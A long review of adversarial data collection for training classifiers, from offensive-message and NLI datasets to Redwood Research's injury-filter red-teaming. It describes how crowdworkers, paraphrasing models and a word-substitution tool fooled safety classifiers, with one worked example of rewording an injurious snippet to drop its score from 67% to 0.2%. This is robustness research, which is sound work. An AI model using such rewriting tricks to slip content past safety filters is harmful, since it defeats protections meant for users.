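Dinan and colleagues asked people to write only offensive messages. The safe examples came from an existing set of friendly conversations, and nobody wrote them to look offensive. The corrections were therefore one-sided, like the 100 knife injuries in the invented example, and the result was similar. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the final classifier caught 86% of the offensive ones, up from 82%, but it also flagged more harmless comments. Only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, down from 85%.

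Nie and colleagues collected examples for all three labels and did not see such a loss. RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at about 91%. Even when they replaced part of the ordinary data with adversarial data, without increasing the total, accuracy on ordinary tests changed by half a point or less.

Their evidence that the model relied less on shortcuts is weaker. They trained a version of RoBERTa on the writers' sentences without the passages. It scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, close to the full model's 48.9% and 44.4%. Without adversarial training, RoBERTa had scored below 25% on both. A model can't determine whether a sentence follows from a passage it hasn't received, so most of the gain in these rounds could have come from patterns in the writers' wording. Nie and colleagues instead think the tests are so hard that even a strong model gains almost nothing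 from the passage.

They also tried challenge sets from another source, including the ones Liu and colleagues had used for inoculation. BERT and XLNet scored well above older models when trained with added adversarial and fact-checking data, but the direct comparison for RoBERTa shows a more modest improvement. With the adversarial data, RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its accuracy on negation and on irrelevant phrases that add word overlap changed by less than 1 point. The numerical gain fits with the writers' frequent use of numbers to fool the model, but simple rules can solve most of the numerical set without comparing any numbers.

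In reading comprehension, the effect on ordinary questions depended on which model the writers had fooled. These are Bartolo and colleagues' F1 scores for RoBERTa after training on 10,000 questions of each kind:

| Training questions | SQuAD | NaturalQuestions | DROP | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 22.1 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 39.9 |
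| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 41.0 |

NaturalQuestions and DROP are outside datasets. NaturalQuestions was collected without a model in the loop, but DROP's writers had to fool BiDAF. Training RoBERTa on questions that fooled the weakest model prepared it for the hardest test almost as well as training it on questions that fooled RoBERTa itself, and lowered its SQuAD score far less.

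Bartolo and colleagues suggest that people write less ordinary questions when they are trying to fool a stronger model. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of sampled SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of questions that fooled BiDAF. Adding the full SQuAD training set to the adversarial questions removed the drop in performance on SQuAD.

### The randomised study

These comparisons did not show whether trying to fool a model caused the differences. Different workers, for instance, had written SQuAD's questions in an earlier project. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with a randomised study of 984 crowdworkers. Of these, 741 wrote questions and the others checked them.

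Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a pre-trained model of the same generation, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three drew from the same pool of 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. The writers wrote five questions per passage and marked each answer in the text.

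Every writer received $0.75 for five questions. Those writing against a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. An answer counted as wrong if its F1 score was below 40%. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

Kaushik and colleagues then built training sets of equal size. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, they took:

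- those three questions, for the "fooled" set
- three of the five at random, whether or not they had fooled BERT, for the "random" set
- three questions about the same passage by writers who had no model to fool, for the ordinary set.

This gave about 11,300 training questions per set for BERT, and they built three larger sets for ELECTRA in the same way. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set and averaged the results. Their main measure was exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model gives exactly the marked answer.

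The first results agreed with the earlier studies. On the three adversarial test sets from *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa did better after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. Kaushik and colleagues give the gains as 9.1 points on questions that had fooled RoBERTa, 9.3 on those that had fooled BERT and 6.2 on those that had fooled BiDAF. (The scores in their table imply 10.2 and 6.3 for the last two.)

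They also tested the models on 12 datasets from other sources, including news articles, school textbooks and biomedical texts. These are RoBERTa's exact-match scores:

| Test dataset | Ordinary questions | Random adversarial questions | Questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| DuoRC | 41.1 | 36.7 | 31.4 |
| HotpotQA | 52.0 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
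| Natural Questions | 47.9 | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| RACE | 29.5 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| RelationExtraction | 72.6 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| SearchQA | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| TextbookQA | 35.6 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

Training on the questions that fooled BERT gave a lower score than ordinary training on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was DROP, the only one whose questions were also written to fool a model. BERT itself scored lower on all 12. When trained on the questions that fooled ELECTRA, RoBERTa scored lower on 10, although most of the losses were smaller.

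Kaushik and colleagues added the 23,100 questions that had originally trained the models to both the adversarial set and the ordinary set, but this did not close the gap. RoBERTa still did worse on 11 datasets when trained on the adversarial mixture than on the ordinary one. It scored almost the same with either mixture on new questions from the same source as the original ones. This may explain why mixing seemed to fix the problem completely in *Beat the AI*, where Bartolo and colleagues added SQuAD questions and then measured the drop in performance on SQuAD. Mixing seems to protect performance on the kind of data that is added, but not necessarily on other kinds.

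### Trying to fool the model and succeeding

In adversarial collection, people write differently because they are trying to fool a model, and researchers normally keep only the questions that succeed. The "random" set makes it possible to measure these two effects separately. Its difference from the ordinary set reflects the change in writing, and its difference from the fooled set reflects the selection. Random assignment and matched passages make it unlikely that different workers or topics explain the results.

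On the three earlier adversarial test sets, RoBERTa averaged 24.3 after training on ordinary questions, 33.5 after training on a random sample of questions written to fool BERT, and 32.8 after training only on those that had fooled it. Keeping only the successful questions therefore added nothing to the gain. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than whether the attempt succeeds.

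Their conclusion fits the gains better than the losses. Excluding DROP, RoBERTa's average score on the outside datasets was 45.7 after training on ordinary questions, 43.0 after training on random adversarial questions, and 38.3 after training only on adversarial questions that had fooled BERT. Almost two thirds of the loss came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. The effect of this selection may be even larger, because the random set also contains some of those questions.

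Wrongly marked answers may have contributed. A question with a wrongly marked answer is likely to count as fooling the model, since even a good model will disagree with that answer. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions in this study. In *Beat the AI*, three people tried to answer each validation and test question. For 12% to 17% of the questions, depending on the collection, none of the three gave the writer's answer. Bartolo and colleagues removed these questions from the tests but did not run the same check on the training questions.

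### What the writers stopped asking

Kaushik and colleagues also compared the kinds of question in each group. These are the counts for BERT, from sets of 1,130 questions:

| First word | Ordinary | Random adversarial | Fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

BERT was probably good at finding names and dates, and writers who noticed this had little reason to keep asking for them. The fooled set has only a third as many "when" questions as the ordinary set. Writers facing ELECTRA also asked less about dates. In samples of 100 questions, writers facing BERT asked more questions that required working with numbers (18 in the random set and 11 in the fooled set, against 7 in the ordinary set), but writers facing ELECTRA did not.

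The bonus added difficult questions to the training data, but it also removed many easy ones that people commonly ask. A few writers asked about the numbers printed in the passage instead of its content, although they had been told not to ask about the text's structure. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit until the model fails, which would keep the data closer to ordinary questions.

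*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), written by people who took part in a later collection, repeats a related concern. Writers may adapt so closely to one model that progress becomes cyclical, and each new model fails where an earlier one succeeded.

### How far the result reaches

The study is strong evidence that one round of adversarial collection can improve a model on adversarial questions while making it worse on most others. However, it covers only one task, in which the answer is always a piece of text from a short passage, and models that were current around 2020. It provides little direct evidence about category boundaries, because finding an answer in a text is different from deciding whether a scene contains an injury.

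Some later comparisons disagreed with it. *Models in the Loop* (2021) also compared ordinary and adversarial collection for question answering, and found that adversarial questions helped models generalise to other domains but slightly lowered their scores on standard tests. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) argued that a single round is too few, because ordinary data gives better results at first and adversarial data does better only after many rounds.

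## From 2021: many rounds of collection, then machine-written examples

Kaushik and colleagues had collected a single round of adversarial questions. Eric Wallace and colleagues suspected that the method needed many more, so they ran twenty, about one a day, for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They reasoned that old tricks stop working on a model that is retrained after every round, so the writers have to find new ones. Over enough rounds, the examples should cover most of what the task requires.

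The task was natural language inference with two labels instead of three, so a hypothesis either follows from a passage or does not. The passages were ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of books, on subjects such as how sound travels, an experiment with yellow fever, and the childhood of the physicist Michael Faraday.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Three separate groups of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses over the same period. One group had no model to fool. The other two used static and dynamic collection, and both began against the same version of RoBERTa, which had already trained on MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset and SNLI, an older collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. A round of dynamic collection went as follows:

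1. A worker received one paragraph and wrote ten hypotheses about it, seeing the model's answer after each one. The worker earned a bonus for every hypothesis that fooled the model and passed the check in step 2.
2. At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more workers labelled it, and the hypothesis stayed in only if four of the five agreed.
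3. The researchers fine-tuned the model on everything collected so far and put the new version in front of the writers.

Each method produced 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. After the checks, 7,684 remained from the group without a model, 7,102 from static collection and 6,911 from dynamic collection.

For the test, three of the researchers wrote 680 new hypotheses about the same paragraphs, and five other specialists wrote 320. One hypothesis, that a piano makes sound because its keys vibrate, contradicts its paragraph. Fifteen crowdworkers labelled every item, and the researchers dropped the 21 items on which nine or fewer chose the correct label. Human accuracy, measured with five further labels per item, was 93.2%. Because none of the writers had a model to fool, the test can directly check the complaint that adversarial data helps only with adversarial questions.

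For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate model. Its gains then levelled off, while the adversarial data continued to help. After round 20, the best model trained on dynamic data scored 84.4%. Dynamic data led to 26% fewer errors than ordinary data, which implies that the model trained on ordinary data scored about 79%.

Wallace and colleagues compared the final models with McNemar's test, which is based on the items that only one of two models gets right. Models trained on dynamic data did better than those trained on ordinary data (p < 0.01) or static data (p < 0.05), and models trained on static data did better than those trained on ordinary data (p < 0.05). These tests account for chance in the choice of test items but not in who wrote the training data, and each method's data was collected only once, from between 104 and 121 workers.

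Dynamic examples cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones, because people took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, since adding ordinary data no longer helped much.

The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, a different model that no writer had tried to fool. ALBERT scored 69.1% before training on any of the new data, 83.1% after training on the ordinary hypotheses, 84.6% with the static ones and 85.8% with the dynamic ones. Training on dynamic data led to 16% fewer errors than training on ordinary data. Most of ALBERT's improvement came from training on any hypotheses about these paragraphs, however people had written them.

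### How the examples differed

Wallace and colleagues cut the three collections to equal size and compared them:

| | No model | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
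| Accuracy of a model that never sees the paragraph | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share labelled "follows" when nearly all words come from the paragraph | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The dynamic examples were the most varied and the hardest to read, although the differences in vocabulary were small. Their grammar also became more complex from round to round, which did not happen with the other two methods. The last row concerns the word-overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues studied. In the dynamic data, high overlap no longer made the answer "follows" more likely.

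The evidence on the other artifact, clues in the hypothesis alone, is weaker. Because the labels are unbalanced, a model that always answered "does not follow" would score about 58% on the ordinary data and 55% on the dynamic data. A model that sees only the hypothesis beats that baseline by about 17 points on the ordinary data and 15 on the dynamic data, so the clues are only slightly weaker in the dynamic data. With only ten paragraphs, such a model could also learn facts about Faraday's family from the training hypotheses, and its score would then be a poor measure of giveaway wording.

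### Coverage without new texts

By round 20 the model had trained on about 700 hypotheses per paragraph, and every test item concerned one of those paragraphs. The test therefore shows that dynamic collection covered more of the inferences people can draw from a paragraph seen in training, but it cannot show whether the model would draw such inferences from a new paragraph.

Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on HANS and on a part of MultiNLI that uses other genres. The three final models and their starting model had comparable accuracy on these tests. Twenty rounds of collection had brought no clear gain on new texts, even on HANS, which targets a shortcut that was less common in the dynamic data. There was no clear loss either, unlike in the randomised study of question answering. But the new data was tiny compared with the more than one million pairs the starting model had already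 trained on, so a large change in either direction would have been surprising.

Wallace and colleagues deliberately used so few paragraphs because they wanted to know what years of dynamic collection would do, but could not run it for that long. With ten paragraphs, 550 hypotheses are enough to change the model noticeably, so the writers face a different model each day and have to find new ways to fool it. Spread over thousands of paragraphs, the same 550 would barely affect the model. Writers have little need to find new approaches when a project retrains its model infrequently, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their injury classifier.

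They hoped that collecting examples on many more paragraphs would make models similarly robust on language inference in general. Their experiment had about 1,100 written hypotheses per paragraph. At that rate, the 163,000 pairs in *Adversarial NLI* would cover only about 150 paragraphs, and at least three people would have to check each hypothesis. A model might need fewer examples per paragraph as the number of paragraphs grows, but this experiment could not show how many fewer.

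### When more rounds stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether a model is guaranteed to keep improving as the rounds go on. They assumed favourable conditions, in which some classifier labels every case correctly, people find all the current model's errors in each round, and the learner gets at most a small share ε of any mixture of data it trains on wrong.

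Let 𝒟 be the distribution of all cases that matter, 𝒟₀ the ordinary data collected at the start, and 𝒟̄ₜ the cases in 𝒟 that the model from round *t* gets wrong. The data for the next round is an equal mixture of everything so far:

$$\mathcal{D}_{t+1}=\text{mix}\big(\mathcal{D}_0,\ \overline{\mathcal{D}}_0,\ \overline{\mathcal{D}}_1,\ \ldots,\ \overline{\mathcal{D}}_t\big)$$

The final classifier is a majority vote of the models from all rounds. If the learner made no errors on its training mixture (ε = 0), no two models would share a mistake, and a vote among three would always be right.

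With a small ε, three rounds still help a great deal. Suppose for simplicity that 𝒟₀ is the same as 𝒟. The argument then runs:

1. The first model is wrong on at most ε of all cases.
2. Half of the second model's training data consists of the first model's errors. Its total error is at most ε, so it is wrong on at most 2ε of either half. Both models are therefore wrong together on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of all cases.
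3. The third model trains on three equal parts and is wrong on at most 3ε of each. It shares at most 3ε² with the first model and, because the second model can be wrong on 2ε of all cases, at most 6ε² with the second.
4. A majority of three is wrong only where at least two are wrong, which is at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

For a learner with 1% error, this guarantees an error of at most 0.11% after three rounds. The guarantee weakens if the ordinary data differs much from the cases that matter.

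Shirali and colleagues then prove that further rounds may not reduce the error below this order. For any number of rounds, and any way of weighting the data or the votes, they construct a case in which the final error is at least ε²/8. In their construction, the early models all share a small set of mistakes, and each also makes many of its own. The shared mistakes are such a small part of each batch of errors that the next model can repeat them without exceeding its permitted ε. The learner can also lose old corrections, because each batch becomes a smaller share of the mixture with every round. An injury classifier could keep missing crush injuries if every round turned up far more failures of other kinds.

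This is a worst-case result, and progress is still possible after the third round. The upper bound of 11ε² is 88 times the lower bound of ε²/8, and the proof does not rule out sequences of models that do better than the worst case.

To see how often unlucky sequences occur, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 photographs and 50 times on SNLI. They kept only examples that a first model had classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible, and gave more weight to the misclassified examples after each round. The average error of the majority vote levelled off above zero on both datasets. Runs that resembled the theoretical bad case early on tended to end with more errors. The networks were very small, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and nobody wrote any new examples, so the simulations provide little evidence about the effect of inventive human writers.

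Wrong labels make this problem worse. Suppose a share δ of cases has random labels, and δ is larger than ε. No model can do well on those cases, so they appear among the errors in every round, and Shirali and colleagues prove that they soon make up a substantial part of the training data. This is a reason to check adversarial labels more strictly than ordinary ones, as Wallace and colleagues did by requiring near-unanimous agreement.

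One remedy is to run the three-round process three times, feeding the errors of each combined classifier into the next run. This lowers the guaranteed bound on the error to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds of collection and is more complicated to organise.

The theory is compatible with the twenty-round experiment, where adversarial data gave better results only after the fourth round. A round in the theory reveals every error the model makes, whereas a round in the experiment produced 550 hypotheses, many of which did not fool the model. It may therefore take many real rounds to equal one theoretical round. Wallace and colleagues stopped at twenty because their models' scores had begun to level off, still almost 9 points below human accuracy. Their experiment cannot show whether shared, rarely corrected mistakes caused the scores to level off there.

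### Imitating human attacks

Human work was still the expensive part of the process, so in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tried to get more out of the attacks already collected. They trained the larger version of BERT on the 16,900 human-written examples from the first round of *Adversarial NLI* and tested whether machine-written imitations of these examples would prepare it for the unseen second and third rounds.

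The language model T5 wrote the imitations. Sinha and colleagues chose it because it was about as good at the task as the classifier they wanted to improve, so any gain would not simply come from a stronger model's knowledge. In direct imitation, T5 learned to write an attacker's hypothesis from a passage and a label. In the other method, a small classifier also adjusted T5's output word by word to keep it consistent with the intended label. This steered version mostly recombined phrases. For example, it combined a hypothesis about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce a claim about population growth in Crystal Mountain.

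These are the classifier's accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Added to the round 1 human examples | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Word substitutions (TextFooler) | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Word substitutions chosen with BERT (BERT-Attack) | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Steered imitations of ordinary examples | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
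| Direct imitations of round 1 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Steered imitations of round 1 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Imitating human attackers improved results on both later rounds by 7 to 11 points, while small word changes did little or made results worse. The gains are some evidence of transfer, since the third round added new kinds of text and the later writers were attacking RoBERTa instead of BERT. But even the best classifier was only about 10 points above chance on round 2.

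The evidence on hate speech is weaker. Sinha and colleagues used the dataset from *Learning from the Worst* and measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hateful entry above a random harmless one. Training with steered imitations of round 2 raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 on the round 2 test, but by only 0.02 on rounds 3 and 4, which is about the size of the standard error.

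It is unclear what the classifier learned from the imitations. Sinha and colleagues inspected 100 generated examples per method and found that 78% of the steered imitations were labelled correctly, but only 39% of the direct ones. Random labels would be right about a third of the time. Yet the direct imitations raised accuracy on round 3 by almost 11 points. TextFooler's examples were labelled correctly 51% of the time, and the correctly labelled ones fooled the original classifier 96% of the time, but training on TextFooler's examples did not help much on any round. Sinha and colleagues suggest that seeing attackers' phrases repeated in slightly different contexts helps the model learn the essence of the attacks. But data with so many wrong labels seems a poor way to teach the boundaries between categories, and the classifier may have learned something about how attackers write.

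The method still needs many human examples. When T5 learned from 1,024 of them, direct imitation raised accuracy on both later rounds, to about 36%. With 500, accuracy on round 2 fell below that of a classifier trained without imitations. Training on imitations also lowered accuracy on MultiNLI and SNLI. The later rounds already existed, so no one tried to fool the improved classifier.

Sinha and colleagues held out later rounds of attacks but did not hold out any whole type of failure. They pooled all the human examples, an approach they call "pattern-agnostic". If the first-round writers had already used numbers to fool the model, for instance, a gain on numerical examples in round 3 would be a gain on a familiar failure in a new setting. The overall scores do not separate such gains from gains on failures absent from round 1.

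### Choosing which failures to train on

By 2026, language models could take over the writing and the checking as well. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, used no new human labels at all, and added a program that decides which failures are worth correcting. They started from a small RoBERTa classifier trained on SNLI. Each round works like this:

1. For a given sentence and intended label, a search finds similar SNLI examples, two for each label. A language model, Llama 4 Scout, sees them and writes a new hypothesis.
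2. The classifier labels the hypothesis. Only its mistakes go forward.
3. Three other language models label each mistake, and it survives only if all three agree with the intended label.
4. A program converts the surviving examples into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones into clusters.
5. A selection program chooses some clusters, within a fixed budget, using facts such as a cluster's size, how badly the classifier does on it and how much it differs from clusters chosen before.
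6. The classifier trains on a mixture of the chosen failures and original SNLI data, and the selection program receives a reward.

A program that chooses among options on the basis of such descriptions, and learns from the reward, is called a contextual bandit. Its reward here is

$$G=\Delta_{\text{rob}}-\beta_f\,\Delta_{\text{forget}}-\beta_c\,\Delta_{\text{cost}}$$

where Δ_rob is the gain on a set of difficult validation examples, Δ_forget is any loss on ordinary ones, and Δ_cost is the share of the budget used. The two β values set how much forgetting and cost count.

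Kazoom and colleagues report that accuracy on *Adversarial NLI* rose from 75.04% to 80.95%. To find out what caused the rise, they changed one part of the method at a time:

| How the training examples were chosen | Accuracy on *Adversarial NLI* |
|---|---|
| Clusters chosen by the bandit | 80.95% |
| Clusters with the highest loss | 78.45% |
| Individual failures, no clusters | 78.20% |
| Random clusters | 76.50% |

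These figures suggest that choosing the right clusters accounts for most of the improvement, but an earlier paper by the same team casts doubt on that. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline with the same writing and checking steps but no clusters or bandit, and that pipeline's best score on *Adversarial NLI* was also 80.95%. The starting and final scores on SNLI (88.48% and 92.60%) and MultiNLI (54.67% and 71.99%) are also identical in both papers.

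The starting score is also surprisingly high. RoBERTa scored 53.7% in the original *Adversarial NLI* study even after training on adversarial examples. For comparison, Kazoom and colleagues list a score of 57.87% for T5-XXL, a far larger model trained on about 685,000 machine-written pairs. Their small classifier, trained only on SNLI, supposedly starts at 75.04%, about 20 points higher than its own score on the easier MultiNLI. They may have used different test examples or a different scoring method. Until that is clear, the result can't be compared with earlier work on the same benchmark.

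The automatic check may remove some of the most useful examples. It kept some 6,000 to 6,600 of the roughly 30,000 hypotheses written with each search method. In *VAULT*, Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge that requiring all three language models to agree may discard borderline cases. Those cases would help a classifier learn where the category boundary lies, while the remaining examples reflect the boundary on which the three models already agree.

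Like Sinha and colleagues, Kazoom and colleagues did not keep any whole type of failure out of training. The bandit leaves out some clusters in each round, but it can choose similar ones later, and the paper does not report accuracy on the clusters it skipped. The bandit's reward also favours failures that resemble those in the validation set. Kazoom and colleagues could have tested transfer by removing one cluster from every round and measuring accuracy on it at the end. Someone would also have to check what that cluster contained, because the program groups examples by sentence meaning and label. A cluster might represent negation errors or numerical reasoning, as the paper suggests, but it could equally consist of sentences about restaurants.

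## 2021 to 2022: a classifier trained to catch every injury

In 2021 Redwood Research set out to train a classifier that would catch every injury in a story, whatever the story's subject or wording. This was a stricter goal than raising a benchmark score. Almost everyone knows what an injury is, so people without special training could recognise the failures. Injuries also stood in for catastrophes that a future AI system must not cause even once. Ziegler and colleagues call the aim of avoiding even one such failure high-stakes reliability.

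### A filter for a story generator

The system combined a generator and a classifier. The generator, a version of GPT-Neo fine-tuned on fan fiction, took three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. The classifier, a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters, took all four sentences and estimated the probability that the last one introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator produced another, up to 100 times.

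Under the labellers' rules, the harm had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death both counted. In training, Ziegler and colleagues also treated every snippet marked "Unsure" as injurious, to make the classifier cautious.

A filter could avoid every injury by rejecting every sentence, so Ziegler and colleagues also measured the quality of the stories. Contractors compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and a score of 50% meant that filtering had not reduced quality. The researchers then chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that the filtered sentence would win at least 48% of the time. The thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the system rejected any sentence whose estimated chance of containing an injury was above about 1 in 500. At these thresholds, the quality score stayed above 49%.

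At these thresholds the classifier flagged about a quarter of all harmless test sentences, which helps explain why it missed so few injuries on random fiction. The harmless sentences it flagged included "And your bodies are so much smaller than ours" and a description of a red button on the back of a truck. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so rejecting a quarter of them did little damage. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, agreed in a podcast interview (AXRP episode 17, 2022) that a task with less freedom would probably suffer more. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* shows a batch of proposed endings to a scene with a nuclear bomb. The only one that passed the filter was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time.

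### Three rounds of attacks

The baseline classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. Injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, so the team used simple rules to find more of them. One rule matched "sliced" near a word like "sword" when no food word like "bread" was nearby.

The attacks came in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote snippets on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it contained an injury and the score was below 5%.
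2. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets, changing names and details. The team kept the paraphrases that the classifier passed as safe.
3. Contractors edited existing injurious snippets with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and, when they clicked on a word, listed plausible replacements in order of how far each would lower the score.

In one rewrite from the third round, the original text had a man looking through binoculars and expecting to search "over a hundred bodies" in a ruined building. The classifier gave this text a 67% chance of describing an injury. Over 23 minutes, an attacker lowered the score to 0.2% by swapping the binoculars for a rifle scope, adding a smuggler and a border, and making the bodies "mummified" and "rotting".

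Human labellers checked the snippets from every round:

| Source | Snippets | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction, for training | 166,210 | 10% |
| Unaided writers, for training | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases, for training | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites, for training | 4,904 | 62% |
| Random fan fiction, for testing | 100,033 | 2.4% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites, for testing | 1,584 | 84% |

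The labellers rejected more than half of the unaided writers' claimed injuries and almost four fifths of the paraphrases, so only about 6,400 of the 18,910 adversarial training snippets were labelled injurious. The rest gave the classifier harmless text written in the style of an attack, which Dinan and colleagues' one-sided collection of offensive messages had lacked. But the classifier already gave most of these harmless snippets low scores, so they were not chosen to correct false alarms.

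People had to check the attacks because no program could reliably tell whether a rewritten passage still contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues reasoned that a model able to do that would make a better classifier than the one under attack. For the same reason, they did not expect much from a language model trained to write attacks. The one they tried often produced harmless passages that one classifier wrongly flagged, and its output had little variety. On AXRP, Ziegler conceded that the argument was somewhat overstated, since a model could still suggest likely failures for people to label.

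*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) reused the human-written attacks to test a method that alters a model's internal activity during training.

### Twice as long to break

To see what each round contributed, Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers, starting with a baseline and adding the data from one more attack each time. Each adversarial snippet replaced an ordinary one, so all four classifiers trained on the same amount of data.

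Contractors then attacked the classifiers for 14 days with the rewriting tool. Each day the team assigned every contractor a classifier at random, without telling them which one it was. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. These are the results for the first and last classifiers, with 95% intervals for the times in brackets:

| | Baseline | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
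| Minutes to find a failure, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes to find a failure, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Misses among 2,447 injurious snippets in random data | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless random snippets flagged | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The doubling is unlikely to be chance, at least for these contractors and this style of attack. But 26 minutes is still a short time to break a classifier that is supposed never to fail. An informal experiment had led the team to think the tool made attackers ten times as fast, but in the timed comparison it made them less than twice as fast.

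Some protection carried over from one method of attack to another. The average time needed for a successful attack rose with each new classifier, including those that had trained on the earlier attacks but had not yet seen any tool-assisted rewrites. But the contractors always came from the same sources, and nobody kept any type of injury out of training. The classifier may have learned about new sorts of injury, or the tool users may only have relied on some of the unaided writers' tricks.

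The final classifier also caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier classifiers. The rewrites that did fool it also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. This suggests that most of its remaining failures were old ones that the training had not fixed, rather than new ones that the training had introduced.

The remaining failures were less blatant. One researcher rated how severe and how likely the injury was in ten successful rewrites per classifier, without knowing which classifier each rewrite had fooled. In the worst rewrite that fooled the baseline, a character who claims to be fine is told to look at his hand, because it is his only one. In the worst that fooled the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died. This is fairly weak evidence because it comes from one rater and 40 snippets, and it covers only the failures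 that contractors happened to submit.

### What two misses can show

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on random fan fiction. The baseline and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious snippets, and one of the classifiers in between missed 3.

Two misses in 2,447 give a rate of about 0.08%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.01% to 0.3%. If adversarial training had halved the rate, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to one, and the test would still have produced two or more about a quarter of the time. Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of a lower rate, since a classifier that misses 0.08% of injuries has about a 14% chance of missing none in a test of this size.

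Showing that one classifier misses half as many injuries as another would take about 57,000 injurious snippets for each, assuming separate samples and the usual standards of 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If 2.4% of random snippets are injurious, that means labelling more than 2 million per classifier. Testing both classifiers on the same snippets would take fewer, but still far more than Redwood had.

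The test also could not rule out modest harm. Ziegler and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence on that point by comparing the classifiers at looser thresholds, where all of them missed more injuries. The adversarially trained classifiers still did about as well as the baseline.

A second measure was the share of finished stories in which an injury got past the filter. The raw test data gives the wrong answer to this, because some prompts are much harder than others. In the middle of a sword fight, the classifier may reject dozens of proposals before it accepts one, and each proposal is another chance to make a mistake. The team therefore gave every accepted snippet *i* a weight:

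$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here *c* is 1 if the labellers found an injury and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the share of 100 fresh continuations of the same prompt that the classifier accepts. If it accepts only 2 of the 100, the snippet counts fifty times as much as one for which it accepts all 100.

By this estimate, 2.4% of outputs contained an injury with no filter, 0.003% with the baseline filter and 0.002% with the final classifier. The intervals for both filters started at zero. Ordinary training and a strict threshold had produced almost all of the improvement before anyone wrote an adversarial example. Ziegler and colleagues warn that even these wide intervals are probably too narrow, because a single missed snippet with a high weight could raise the estimate substantially.

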